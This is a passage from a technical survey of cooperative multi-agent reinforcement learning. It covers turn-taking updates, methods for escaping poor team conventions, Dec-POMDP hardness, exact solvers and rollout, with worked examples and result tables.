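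The clearest evidence comes from three tasks in which two simulated hands handle objects. HAPPO did better than MAPPO on all three, even though MAPPO gave each agent its own network. HAPPO also did at least as well as a single agent trained to control both hands. Network sharing can't explain the results of Su and colleagues' experiments either, since neither alternate nor independent Q-learning shared networks.

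Updating agents in sequence adds little computing time. HAPPO's updates took about twice as long as MAPPO's on most robot tasks, but simulating the robots took far longer than updating the networks, so two full runs of ten million steps took 8–9% longer with HAPPO than with MAPPO.

### Which order?

In the random game, the order in which the three agents learned made almost no difference as long as it stayed fixed. A random order lowered the reward, though the reward was still higher than with independent learning. Su and colleagues suggest that agents update unevenly when the order is random. Even if every agent gets one turn per round, the last agent in one round is also the first in the next a third of the time. Its second turn is then largely wasted, because its partners haven't changed since its first.

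Zhong and colleagues found the opposite for HAPPO. On a walking robot with two agents, a fixed order did worse than a random one throughout training. With six agents, it learned faster at first but ended lower. The two methods' results may differ because HAPPO updates all the agents from one batch and multiplies the weights along the sequence. If each earlier agent changes a probability by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, the tenth agent's samples can have weights anywhere from 0.13 to 5.2, so a few samples can dominate its update. A random order spreads this noise across the agents instead of always giving the same agent the noisiest data. The convergence proof also requires every agent to have some chance of going first.

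To speed up learning, A2PO uses a partly greedy rule to choose which agent updates next. It also adjusts how much each agent's policy may change, to limit the non-stationarity that earlier updates cause.

The order in which agents learn matters more when they also act in turn and see earlier actions. Suppose agent B in the climbing game sees agent A's action before choosing its own. If B learns first and finds the best reply to each of A's three actions, A can then choose among rewards of 11, 7 and 6, and the team gets 11. If A learns first while B always plays b2, A chooses a2, and B then learns to answer a2 with b1. B still answers a0 and a1 with b2, which earns 0, so A stays with a2 and the team is stuck at 6.

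*SeeUPO* (2026) applies this idea, known as backward induction, to language-model agents that act in sequence. Its experiments with the Qwen-3 model on AppWorld and BFCL-v4, two tests of using software tools, compare updating the agents in the order they act, in reverse and at random. Random order failed in these experiments, even though it works for agents that act at the same time. A drawback of learning backwards is that the last agent must learn good replies even to messages its partner rarely sends, and a language model can send far more messages than the three actions in this example.

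### Teams of language models

Researchers have begun to train pairs of language models in turn, usually with one model preparing the work for the other. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to plan how to solve a problem and another to carry out the plan. Both start as copies of the same model with seven or eight billion parameters. In each phase, one stays frozen while the other trains by reinforcement learning.

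In theory, the planner should choose the plan that works best once the solver has adapted to it, which goes beyond a best response to the solver's current behaviour. With a shared reward, that plan and the solver's best reply would be the team optimum, because they are the best pair over all plans and replies. But a planner trained with a frozen solver learns only what works with the solver's current behaviour.

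For all three starting models, ReMA beat reinforcement learning on a single model on average across the mathematics benchmarks. This shows the benefit of splitting the task between two models and training both, but it doesn't show that alternating their training helps. For longer exchanges between planner and solver, Wan and colleagues gave both roles the same network and trained them at the same time, to avoid repeatedly swapping models in and out of memory.

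Li, Gan and colleagues (2026) compare training schedules in *EviDARL*. One agent writes a program that extracts the relevant evidence from several data tables, and the other answers a question from that evidence. Both agents share a frozen model with eight billion parameters, and each has its own set of trainable weights, about 1% of the model's size. After fine-tuning on examples from GPT-5.5, the agents learn in three cycles. In each cycle, the answering agent trains for one epoch (one pass through the data), and then the evidence agent does the same.

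The table shows results on 323 test questions, which each need two or three tables. The last two columns cover only the two-table questions and give the share of programs that ran and, among those, the share that produced enough evidence to answer.

| Schedule | Correct, two tables | Correct, three tables | Programs that ran | Evidence sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 58.8% | 53.9% | 86.0% | 62.1% |
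| Single pass, each agent once | 44.8% | 31.7% | 97.7% | 45.8% |
| Switch every epoch | 70.6% | 61.8% | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| Switch every half-epoch | 69.2% | 61.8% | 95.5% | 71.1% |
| Switch every step, after one full cycle | 65.2% | 59.8% | 94.1% | 69.2% |

Alternating clearly beat the single pass, but the single pass did much worse than fine-tuning alone. If the single pass began from the same fine-tuned models, its reinforcement learning made the pair worse. The programs ran more often but collected less useful evidence. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the evidence agent being unable to respond to what the answering agent learned later. That explains missing gains but not a loss. The single pass also trained the evidence agent first, whereas the alternating schedules trained the answering agent first so that it could judge the evidence reliably. The comparison therefore can't separate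 the effect of repeating the turns from the effect of their order.

The difference between switching every epoch and every half-epoch is three questions out of 323, too small to mean anything. Switching every step led to 14 fewer correct answers, which fits Su and colleagues' finding that very short turns can hurt. But Li and colleagues don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

A further experiment trained only one agent and left the other as the original model without fine-tuning. The untrained pair answered 20.4% of the questions correctly. Training only the evidence agent raised this to 50.8%, and training only the answering agent raised it to 22.3%. Training both agents in turn after fine-tuning raised it to 67.8%.

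The agents' rewards differ. The answering agent earns 1 for a correct answer. The evidence agent earns 0.7 if its partner answers correctly, 0.2 for including the necessary columns and 0.1 for correct formatting, minus some penalties. If an update earned the evidence agent the full column reward where it had earned none before, its total reward would rise even if correct answers became 28 percentage points less likely. An accepted update can therefore lower the team's success rate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that alternation does not guarantee convergence.

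ReMA and *SeeUPO* also call simultaneous updating unstable, but neither includes it in its comparisons. ReMA's main comparison is with single models, and the three orders in *SeeUPO* are all sequential. These experiments therefore don't establish whether teams of language models learn better by taking turns than by training at the same time. For smaller networks, direct comparisons favour taking turns on the harder robot tasks and show little difference on many of the easier ones.

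## Can a team escape a poor convention?

Two agents that both play $a$ in the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10 earn 2, and an agent that switches alone lowers the team's payoff by 12, so they will never escape this convention by best-responding in turn. A remedy has to change what the agents maximise, how they choose their replies, or how many may switch at once.

### Counting on the partner

Sinha and colleagues change the objective. Their algorithm, risk-seeking conservative policy iteration, makes two additions to iterated best response. The first replaces the average reward with the entropic risk measure,

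$$\mathcal{R}(X) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],$$

where $X$ is the uncertain reward and $\lambda > 0$ sets how strongly the agent favours high outcomes. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, $\mathcal{R}$ approaches the ordinary average. Here is how an agent in the small game values its two actions if its partner plays $a$ with probability 0.9:

| $\lambda$ | Value of $a$ | Value of $b$ |
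|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 0.80 | −8.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 3.70 |

The −10 outcomes contribute almost nothing after exponentiation, so the agent effectively compares $0.1e^{6\lambda}$ with $0.9e^{2\lambda}$. It prefers $b$ when $e^{4\lambda} > 9$, or $\lambda > (\ln 9)/4 \approx 0.55$.

In a one-shot game, this amounts to replacing each reward $r$ with $e^{\lambda r}$ and then best-responding. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards 2, 6 and −10 become about 7.4, 403 and 0.00005. An agent now plays $a$ only if its partner plays $a$ more than 98% of the time, compared with 57% before. In the climbing game, when $\lambda$ is above about 0.13, whichever agent moves first against a random partner picks its part of the optimum, and the team earns 11 instead of 7.

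But $e^{\lambda r}$ rises whenever $r$ does, so every pure-strategy equilibrium is still an equilibrium. If the partner is certain to play $a$, then playing $b$ earns −10, and no positive $\lambda$ makes that better than the 2 from playing $a$. Optimism lets a team reach 6 from more starting points, but it doesn't help a team that has already settled on 2.

### Moving only part of the way

This makes the second addition necessary. Ordinary best responses become deterministic after one round, and from then on an agent has nothing to be optimistic about. Mahajan (2026), in *Efficiently searching for good agent state based policies in Dec-POMDPs*, gives this as the reason that the plain procedure stalls even for a single agent with one bit of memory. The remedy comes from conservative policy iteration, a single-agent method of 2002. The agent moves only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to its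 best response:

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\pi_i^{\text{best}}.$$

Every action that the starting policy allowed then keeps some probability.

The agents should finish by maximising the real reward, so Sinha and colleagues start with a positive $\lambda$, lower it steadily to 0, and keep it there until nothing changes. How quickly $\lambda$ falls matters. Suppose both agents start at 0.9 and $\alpha = 0.1$, so that each move towards $b$ multiplies an agent's probability of $a$ by 0.9.

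| Round | Agent 2's probability of $a$ when agent 1 moves | $\lambda$ that agent 1 needs to prefer $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0 |

If $\lambda$ stays at 0.6 for five rounds and then drops to 0, the agents still go on to earn 6. If $\lambda$ instead falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0 over successive rounds, agent 1 turns back in the second round and the team ends at 2.

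### What the combination achieves

In a Dec-POMDP, Sinha and colleagues give each agent a small number of memory states. At every step, the agent uses its latest observation and its memory to choose an action and what to remember next. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each agent at each step, it computes the value of every choice with all the other choices held fixed, averages over what the agent can't see, and applies the partial update.

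They prove that, for a fixed $\lambda$, no update lowers the risk-seeking objective and the process converges. The quantity inside the logarithm is linear in one agent's probabilities at one step, so moving part of the way to a better policy yields part of the gain. There is no such proof for a falling $\lambda$, because the objective changes as the agents learn, and no proof that the process ends at a better point than plain turn-taking would.

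The guarantee at the end point is also weaker than a Nash equilibrium. It rules out gains from changing an agent's behaviour at any single step, but not gains from changing two steps together. This difference matters in Dec-Tiger. With ten steps and two memory states, the results were:

| Version | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Neither addition | −20 |
| Risk-seeking only | −20 |
| Partial updates only | 8.42 |
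| Both | 13.76 |
| Best known | 15.18 |

Two agents that always listen earn a total reward of −20, but this isn't an equilibrium. One agent could store a sound in its memory, listen again, and open a door at the last step if the two sounds agree, which would raise the total to −14.28. But storing the sound doesn't help while the agent's later policy ignores its memory, and using the memory doesn't help while it holds no information. The agent is in effect stuck in a poor convention with its own later self. Partial updates help because the memory then keeps a little information by chance.

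Partial updates alone were not enough in box-pushing, where two agents must push a large box together. Over ten steps, agents using only partial updates earned 55.95, compared with 223.78 for agents using both additions. The versions without partial updates earned at most 103.25. All the versions used the same settings, and Sinha and colleagues don't report tuning them separately for the reduced versions. Those versions might have done better with their own settings.

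Over 100 steps, the full algorithm with two memory states does very well on three of the four problems:

| Problem | Two memory states | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 120.30 | 170.91 |
| Recycling robots | 308.79 | 308.79 |
| Box-pushing | 2,352.18 | 2,433.51 |
| Mars rovers | 252.63 | 249.92 |

Part of the Dec-Tiger shortfall comes from limited memory. Agents with one memory state earned −123.01, those with three earned 145.14 and those with four earned 152.04. The search also misses better policies. Over 50 steps, agents with four states earned 69.71, less than the 71.64 earned by agents with three, although four states allow every policy that three do. In the Mars rover problem, agents with a single memory state, which can remember nothing, already earned 252.63, so memory matters much less in this problem than its size suggests.

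Each figure is the best of five random starts, with $\alpha$ and the initial $\lambda$ tuned for each problem. The earlier methods are faster because they look at only the last three or four observations.

### Optimism about the wrong thing

The risk measure treats uncertainty about the partner's action and randomness in the payoff the same way, so optimism can lead a team to a worse equilibrium. Suppose two agents earn 5 if both choose action 1. If both choose action 2, they earn 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, which is 3 on average. If they differ, they earn nothing. Against a partner who chooses at random, the ordinary best response is action 1, and the team earns 5. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent instead values action 1 at 4.3 and action 2 at 8.1, so both agents shift towards action 2. Once each plays action 1 less than 3/8 of the time, lowering $\lambda$ doesn't bring them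 back, because an agent that switched to action 1 alone would earn less on average.

Earlier optimistic methods had the same weakness. In distributed Q-learning, an agent raises its estimate of an action after a good result and ignores bad ones, assuming that a teammate was experimenting. This provably leads to the team optimum when rewards and transitions are deterministic, but according to *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, it performs poorly when they are random. Hysteretic Q-learning and lenient learning reduce the effect of bad results instead of ignoring them entirely. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes most optimistic methods as heuristic, despite their success in experiments.

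### Mistakes that favour better outcomes

A team can also escape if its agents sometimes choose a worse reply. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent moves at a time and picks action $a_i$ with probability proportional to

$$e^{J(a_i,\,a_{-i})/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. As it approaches 0, the agent almost always plays a best response, and mistakes that lose more reward become much rarer than those that lose less.

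In the long run, the team plays each joint action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{J(a)/\tau}$. Let $x$ and $y$ be two joint actions that differ in one agent's choice. When that agent moves, it goes from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $x$ with probabilities in the ratio $e^{J(y)/\tau}$ to $e^{J(x)/\tau}$. If the team visits $x$ and $y$ in the stated proportions, it moves from $x$ to $y$ as often as from $y$ to $x$, so the proportions persist. As $\tau$ shrinks, the team spends nearly all its time at the optimum. In a potential game, the agents favour the maximum of the potential in the same way.

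The theorem says nothing about how long this takes. In the small game, the team can only get from 2 to 6 through −10.

| $\tau$ | Long-run share of time at 6 | Average number of turns to get from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 71% | 44 |
| 2 | 88% | 810 |
| 1 | 98% | 326,000 |

The wait grows like $e^{12/\tau}$, where 12 is the loss the first mover must accept. A larger reward at the optimum keeps the team there longer but doesn't shorten this wait.

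Log-linear learning does much better when leaving the poor convention lowers the team's reward only slightly. In the ten-agent game from earlier, the team earns 10 if everyone chooses 1, and otherwise a tenth of the number who choose 0. Ordinary turn-taking reaches the optimum from 1 in 512 random starts. With log-linear learning at temperature $\tau = 1$, a team that starts with everyone on 0 reaches it in about 2,000 turns on average and then spends 93% of its time there. With twenty agents at the same temperature, the share falls to about 1%, because there are so many other joint actions. Halving the temperature raises it to 99%, but the team then takes about three million turns to first reach the optimum.

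An agent needs to know what each of its actions would earn against its partners' current actions, as it does for a best response, and only one agent may move at a time. The proofs of this kind that *Decentralized Learning for Optimality* reviews are for games in which the agents face the same one-shot situation every round. In a Markov game, each "action" would be a whole policy, which takes a long time to evaluate.

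Yan, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Evaluation and Seeking for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Best Response*, extend the idea to Markov games by treating whole policies as actions and estimating their payoffs by simulation. They score the joint policies that best responses eventually settle on or cycle among, and perturb the best responses so that, in the long run, only the highest-scoring joint policies appear with noticeable probability. This requires the designer to know a lower bound on the gap between the best score and the second best. Without that bound, the method can still guarantee scores within any chosen tolerance of the best.

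### Agents that remember better times

Another remedy is to have agents remember the best reward they have seen, as in Safe Experimentation Dynamics, a method for repeated one-shot games. Each agent keeps a baseline action, occasionally tries another, and adopts the new action if the reward beats its previous best. All the agents see the same reward, so when two of them happen to experiment in the same round and earn 6, both adopt $b$. If each tries its other action in 5% of rounds, this takes 400 rounds on average. In the ten-agent game, where all ten have to experiment at once, it takes about ten trillion rounds.

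Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel extend the idea to Markov games with random transitions in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. To their knowledge, they were the first to prove that independent learners reach the team optimum in such games. They build on the phased Q-learning described earlier, in which no agent changes its baseline policy during a phase. At the end of each phase, an agent now does the following:

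1. It adds up its estimated values for its current policy over all states to get a score.
2. It compares this with its best score from the last $W$ phases, less a small tolerance. This is its aspiration level.
3. If it meets the aspiration level, it best-responds with inertia as before, but with a very small probability $\gamma$ it picks a policy at random.
4. If it falls short, it picks a random policy with a much larger probability $\kappa$. Otherwise it follows some other rule, such as best-responding with inertia.

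The score estimates are noisy, so the agent discards those older than $W$ phases. Otherwise, a single lucky estimate would set a standard that no policy could meet.

The proof compares how often the team leaves the optimum with how often it finds it. Suppose first that the agents always know whether they are at an optimum. Let $\ell$ be the sum of the agents' probabilities $\gamma_i$. In each phase, they leave an optimum with probability at most $\ell$. From anywhere else, agent $i$ picks its part of a given optimum by chance with probability at least $\kappa_i$ divided by the number of deterministic policies it has. Let $f$ be the product of these chances over all the agents, so that they find the optimum together with probability at least $f$. In the long run, departures and arrivals balance, so the share of phases spent at an optimum is at least

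$$\frac{f}{f + \ell}.$$

With long enough phases and a long enough $W$, the real agents' scores are accurate enough that they behave almost like these idealised agents. So for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability of being at an optimum eventually stays above $1-\varepsilon$ under suitable settings.

Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a two-agent team with two states and two actions, where each agent has four policies. One state carries a high penalty, and the agents must accept an extra penalty for one step to leave it. The game has one team optimum and three worse equilibria. The table compares the measured share of phases at the optimum with the value given by the formula, for agents that mostly best-respond when dissatisfied ($\kappa = \gamma + 0.1$) and for agents that choose entirely at random when dissatisfied ($\kappa = 1$).

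| $\gamma$ | Best responses: measured | Best responses: formula | Random choice: measured | Random choice: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 1% | 43% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 4% | 78% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 6% | 86% | 86% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 24% | 95% | 97% |

The formula describes random choice almost exactly because it counts only lucky guesses. Best responses did much better than the formula predicts, because the agents only had to find by chance a policy from which best responses lead to the optimum.

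The guarantee therefore depends on random search, which doesn't scale. Two agents with three actions and ten states have about 3.5 billion joint policies. If only one is optimal, finding it by random guessing would take that many phases on average, and in the experiments a phase lasted 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel do not prove a rate of convergence.

As in the original phased method, the agents must see the full state and share the same phase lengths, but they needn't observe one another. They also need a safe tolerance for the aspiration level, which again depends on the game. Because the agents keep experimenting, the team never settles permanently unless a designer fixes each agent's aspiration level in advance, between the value of the optimum and the value of everything else. That requires knowing roughly how good the optimum is.

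### Letting several agents move together

The simplest way out of the convention worth 2 is for both agents to switch to $b$ together. If groups of up to $k$ agents can choose their actions jointly, the earlier convergence proof still holds, since every accepted change raises the shared reward. The process then stops only where no such group can raise the reward further. Letting pairs choose jointly is enough to reach the optimum in the small game and the climbing game, and it also solves the earlier signalling problem, where one agent has to raise a flag and the other has to check it.

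With ten agents who have five actions each, checking every group of a given size means comparing this many combinations:

| Group size | Groups | Combinations to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 1,125 |
| 3 | 120 | 15,000 |
| 5 | 252 | 787,500 |
| 10 | 1 | 9,765,625 |

Letting larger groups switch together doesn't always raise the reward gradually. When everyone chooses 0 in the ten-agent game, the reward falls from 1 to 0.1 if nine agents switch to 1. It rises only if all ten switch, so a team that checks every smaller group does nearly all the computation of a full search without finding an improvement.

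In problems that last many steps, a group whose members all see the state can plan as if it were a single agent with more actions. If its members see different things, the group's problem is itself a Dec-POMDP. Finding an optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Dec-Tiger has only two agents, so a group of two is the whole team, and its best response is the optimal plan that iterated best response was meant to avoid computing.

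Joint Policy Search, which Tian and colleagues published in 2020, reduces the computation needed to evaluate joint policy changes in games with hidden information. It splits the effect of a joint change into contributions from separate decision points, so it can assess the change without evaluating the whole game again. They proved that in small games the method never makes the team worse off, and they used it to improve agents that bid in bridge. It can still leave the team short of the optimum.

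Game theorists have studied group moves mostly for agents with separate rewards. A joint action is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group can change its actions so that every member gains. In a team with a shared reward, a strong equilibrium is the team optimum, because otherwise all the agents could move to the optimum together and gain. With separate rewards, a strong equilibrium may not exist. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2018) bounds how poor one can be when it does. If an extra participant never lowers the group's total reward and each agent earns at least what it adds to that total, every strong equilibrium earns at least half the optimum, whereas an ordinary equilibrium among $n$ agents may earn only $1/n$ of it.

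The proof removes agents one at a time. If all the agents moved to the optimum, at least one would not gain, because the current joint action is a strong equilibrium. If that agent kept its current action and the others moved to their parts of the optimum, at least one of them would not gain either, and so on until no agents are left. Each agent therefore already earns at least what it would have earned in the move that led to its removal, and adding up these rewards gives the bound.

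Bachrach and colleagues also consider groups that keep making joint best responses without settling. If each group maximises its total reward, the long-run average with $n$ agents is at least the strong-equilibrium bound divided by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. For ten agents, the guarantee falls from 50% to about 17%.

Requiring every member to gain can keep agents in a poor arrangement. Under the earlier rule for sharing the value of a site, two robots at a site worth 100 each received 42, although one of them could have covered a site worth 40. A joint plan to send one robot there would raise its partner's reward from 42 to 100 but lower its own to 40. That robot would refuse unless its partner could give it some of the gain.

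## How does it compare with planning for the whole team at once?

Iterated best response can be compared with several kinds of central planning. In one, a planner sees the full state and controls every agent. In another, it plans for agents that must each act on their own observations. In a third, called centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents pool their experience only while they learn.

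If every agent sees the state, the agents can carry out a central plan without central control, because each can look up its own part. A fair comparison then measures how much work iterated best response saves and how much reward it loses. If the agents see different things, a planner with more information can earn rewards that no team of separate agents could.

This difference is large in Dec-Tiger over ten steps. A planner that saw the tiger would have both agents open the treasure's door at every step and earn 200. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) calculate in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* that a planner that heard both agents' sounds but couldn't see the tiger would earn 60.51, and that the best policy for agents that can't share their sounds earns 15.18. The risk-seeking method described earlier earned 13.76 with two memory states, which is 91% of the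 best value without sharing but only 23% of the value with it.

| Problem | Steps | Best with separate observations | Best with pooled observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 60.51 |
| Medical evacuation at sea | 7 | 3.27 | 6.62 |
| Mars rovers | 6 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Box-pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −6.98 |

In box-pushing and firefighting, pooling information adds almost nothing, so a lack of communication can't explain a poor result there. In the evacuation problem, agents that could share information only under certain conditions earned 6.36, nearly as much as they would with full pooling.

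Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a team's best value never decreases as its agents go from keeping observations separate, to sharing them one step late, to sharing them immediately, to seeing the state. The values that assume more information are easier to compute, so planners use them as upper bounds on the value with separate observations.

### The cost of comparing joint actions

Consider ten agents with five actions each who all see the state. In each state, a planner that checks every joint action compares 9,765,625 options, while agents taking turns compare 50 per round, as in the earlier table of group sizes. Even a thousand rounds would take 50,000 comparisons. With twenty agents, the planner compares about 95 trillion options and a round takes 100 comparisons.

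The planner gets the team optimum for its extra work, while the agents may stop at any equilibrium. Bertsekas offers a compromise in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*. Rollout is a way to improve a simple rule, called the base policy, while the team is acting. Before each step, it tries out the possible actions in simulation, assumes that everyone follows the base policy afterwards, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. In ordinary rollout the options are joint actions. In the agent-by-agent version, they are the actions of one agent at a time:

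1. Agent 1 tries each of its actions while the others take their base actions, and keeps the best one.
2. Agent 2 does the same, with agent 1's new action held fixed and the remaining agents on their base actions.
3. The other agents follow in order, and then all of them act.
4. The team moves to the next state and starts again.

This is a single round of best responses in which each agent chooses only its next action. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs 50 sets of simulations per step.

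Bertsekas illustrates it with spiders that hunt flies. Two flies sit still at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and two spiders start at 6 and 8. Under the base policy, each spider walks towards the nearest fly and goes right if there is a tie. Both spiders therefore go right, and the one from 8 reaches the fly at 10 after two steps. Both then walk back for the other fly, and the whole hunt takes ten steps.

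With rollout, spider 1 compares its two moves. Going right leads to the same ten steps. Going left to 5 leads to eight, because spider 1 would be closer to the far fly when spider 2 catches the near one, even though the base policy would turn it round after this move. So spider 1 goes left, and spider 2 keeps going right. At the next step, spider 1 again finds that left is better, with six steps against eight. The spiders split up, though no spider planned to and the base policy never splits them, and they catch both flies after six steps, which is the optimum.

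From any state, the method is guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy, because each agent can always keep its current action. Turn-taking never lowers a team's reward for the same reason.

The guarantee holds only if all the agents see the current state and each knows what the agents before it have chosen. Otherwise two agents may both make a switch that helps only if just one of them makes it, as in Zhong and colleagues' small example. In a similar example from Bertsekas, the cost doubles if neither agent knows the other's choice, and falls to zero if the second agent knows the first one's. When the state is hidden, the agents also need a common estimate of it, so they must pool their observations. The method therefore doesn't solve a Dec-POMDP.

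Agent-by-agent rollout also can't improve a base policy that is already an equilibrium, such as both agents playing $a$ in the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10. Ordinary rollout compares all four joint actions and finds the one with payoff 6. Bertsekas expects such base policies to be rare in practice, since a base policy is usually a rule of thumb that single agents can easily improve. In sample computations with spiders on a grid, the agent-by-agent version did about as well as ordinary rollout, and both did much better than the base policy.

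Ordinary rollout doesn't always do better over a whole task, either. Both versions choose moves as if the team will follow the base policy afterward, so the move that is better under that assumption may turn out worse when the team keeps improving its later moves. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) notes that nobody knows in general whether ordinary rollout is better, even though it takes much more computation.

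### Why separate observations make planning so hard

A policy in a Dec-POMDP specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations, so the number of policies grows very fast with the number of steps. In Dec-Tiger, each agent has about $4 \times 10^{60}$ policies for seven steps and about $10^{488}$ for ten.

Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that finding an optimal policy for a Dec-POMDP with a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. This is a stronger result than showing that there are many possible policies, since a clever method may not need to search them all. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. These Dec-POMDPs belong to it because a policy can be exponentially long and takes exponential time to evaluate. "Complete" means that every other problem in the class can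 be efficiently translated into a Dec-POMDP. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, so Dec-POMDPs in general have none either.

The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor with a few types of tile, given rules about which types may lie next to each other. A floor with $2^{20}$ squares on each side has about a trillion squares in total. Deciding whether a valid tiling exists is NEXP-complete when the side doubles with each extra binary digit in the coordinates. The proof turns this puzzle into a game for two agents. Each agent privately receives the coordinates of one square, in 40 binary digits, and names a type of tile. The team receives a penalty if both agents have the same square and name different types, or if they have neighbouring squares and name types that may not lie next to each other.

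Neither agent knows which square its partner has, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole floor. The game has a short description, but a perfect policy for it contains a solution to the tiling puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they could pick two tiles that fit without solving the whole puzzle.

Iterated best response can get stuck in this game. Suppose both agents follow the same tiling, and it has one clash. If one agent alone changes a tile, it removes the clash in some cases but disagrees with its partner whenever both receive that square.

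A single planner with a partial view of the state has an easier problem. Oliehoek and colleagues note that it is PSPACE-complete for a fixed number of steps, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps exponential time. An agent's turn is a problem of this easier type if its partners have fixed-size controllers like those in Inf-JESP. Sinha and colleagues note that the hardness result for team planning also covers approximate solutions. With an unlimited number of steps, team planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case.

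### What exact solvers can handle

Worst-case results don't rule out solving particular problems. *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the leading exact solver, RS-MAA\*. Al-Husseini and colleagues still called it the state of the art in 2026.

The solver builds a joint policy piece by piece and keeps a tree of unfinished policies. For each one, it computes an upper bound on what the finished policy could earn, by assuming that the agents tell each other their observations once, partway through the game, which can only help them. It always extends the policy with the highest bound and stops when that policy is complete, because no other policy can then do better.

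At each step, earlier solvers of this family chose the actions for all agents and all their possible memories at once. In Dec-Tiger, that gives an unfinished policy 9 possible extensions at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth. RS-MAA\* chooses one action for one agent with one memory at a time, so an unfinished policy has only three extensions, though the search tree is much deeper. It also merges memories for which the same action is provably optimal.

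With 16 gigabytes of memory and an hour of computing, it solved the following:

| Problem | Most steps solved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 1,500 | 113 |
| Dec-Tiger | 12 | 762 |
| Mars rovers | 9 | 160 |
| Firefighting, three houses | 6 | 281 |
| Box-pushing | 5 | 6 |

The previous limit for Dec-Tiger was six steps. Recycling can plan so many more steps because the number of memories that matter stays constant as the game gets longer. The box-pushing result needed settings tuned to that problem, and the standard settings ran out of memory at five steps. All these problems have two agents and few states.

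For longer tasks, planners no longer prove that their solutions are optimal. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) limits agents' memory to recent observations and discards parts of the search tree. It also computes upper bounds on the team's performance in long tasks by solving an easier problem in which the state is revealed from time to time. Such a bound can also be used to calculate the most a team could be losing at the equilibrium it reached through iterated best response.

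### Choosing for one agent at a time without losing the optimum

Central planners can also work through the agents one by one. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, rely on the fact that the best joint choice can be written as a sequence of single choices:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_n} Q(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \max_{a_1} \Big( \max_{a_2} \big( \cdots \max_{a_n} Q(a_1, \dots, a_n) \big) \Big).$$

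In a Dec-POMDP, each $a_i$ is a rule that gives agent $i$'s action at the current step for each memory the agent might have.

Unlike agents that learn in turn, a planner that chooses actions in sequence considers the possible later choices when making the first. In the game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10, suppose agent 2 currently plays $a$. Under iterated best response, agent 1 values $a$ at 2 and $b$ at −10, so it plays $a$. The planner values $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 6, because agent 2 can still choose $b$ as well.

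To do this, the planner needs a value for each unfinished choice. Its summary of the situation is a probability for every combination of state and agents' memories, and it learns values for these summaries. Choosing rules for all the agents at once can take double-exponential time, whereas choosing one agent's rule takes time polynomial in the size of the summary. But with $n$ agents the planner makes $n$ times as many choices, and the summary can still grow exponentially with the number of steps.

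Peralez and colleagues ran two versions of their planner for an hour each on one processor core. In box-pushing with 100 steps, the version that chose the agents' actions in sequence scored 2,366, while the version that chose them all at once ran out of time and scored 1,895. In separate experiments by Sinha and colleagues, the risk-seeking form of iterated best response scored 2,352 with two memory states, nearly matching the sequential planner and beating the simultaneous one.

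### What central learning can add

A central learner without a model of the task can still collect what all the agents see and do, and store a value for every joint action. It can then change several agents' actions together. Given enough exploration, it finds the joint action with a reward of 11 in the climbing game, however bad the team's current policies are.

A central learner can also coordinate exploration, which Du and colleagues list among the main difficulties of learning in teams. In the ten-agent game where the team earns 10 only if everyone chooses 1, agents that experimented independently in 5% of rounds needed about ten trillion rounds to find the optimum. A central learner that tries a completely random joint action in 5% of rounds finds it after about 20,000 rounds on average, and one that gives all the agents the same randomly chosen action in those rounds finds it after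 about 40.

A central learner can also choose between equally good conventions. In the matching game, both agents could learn the full table of rewards and still fail if one plays 1 and the other plays 2, each expecting the other to match. A shared rule for breaking ties solves this, and a central learner can assign both actions itself.

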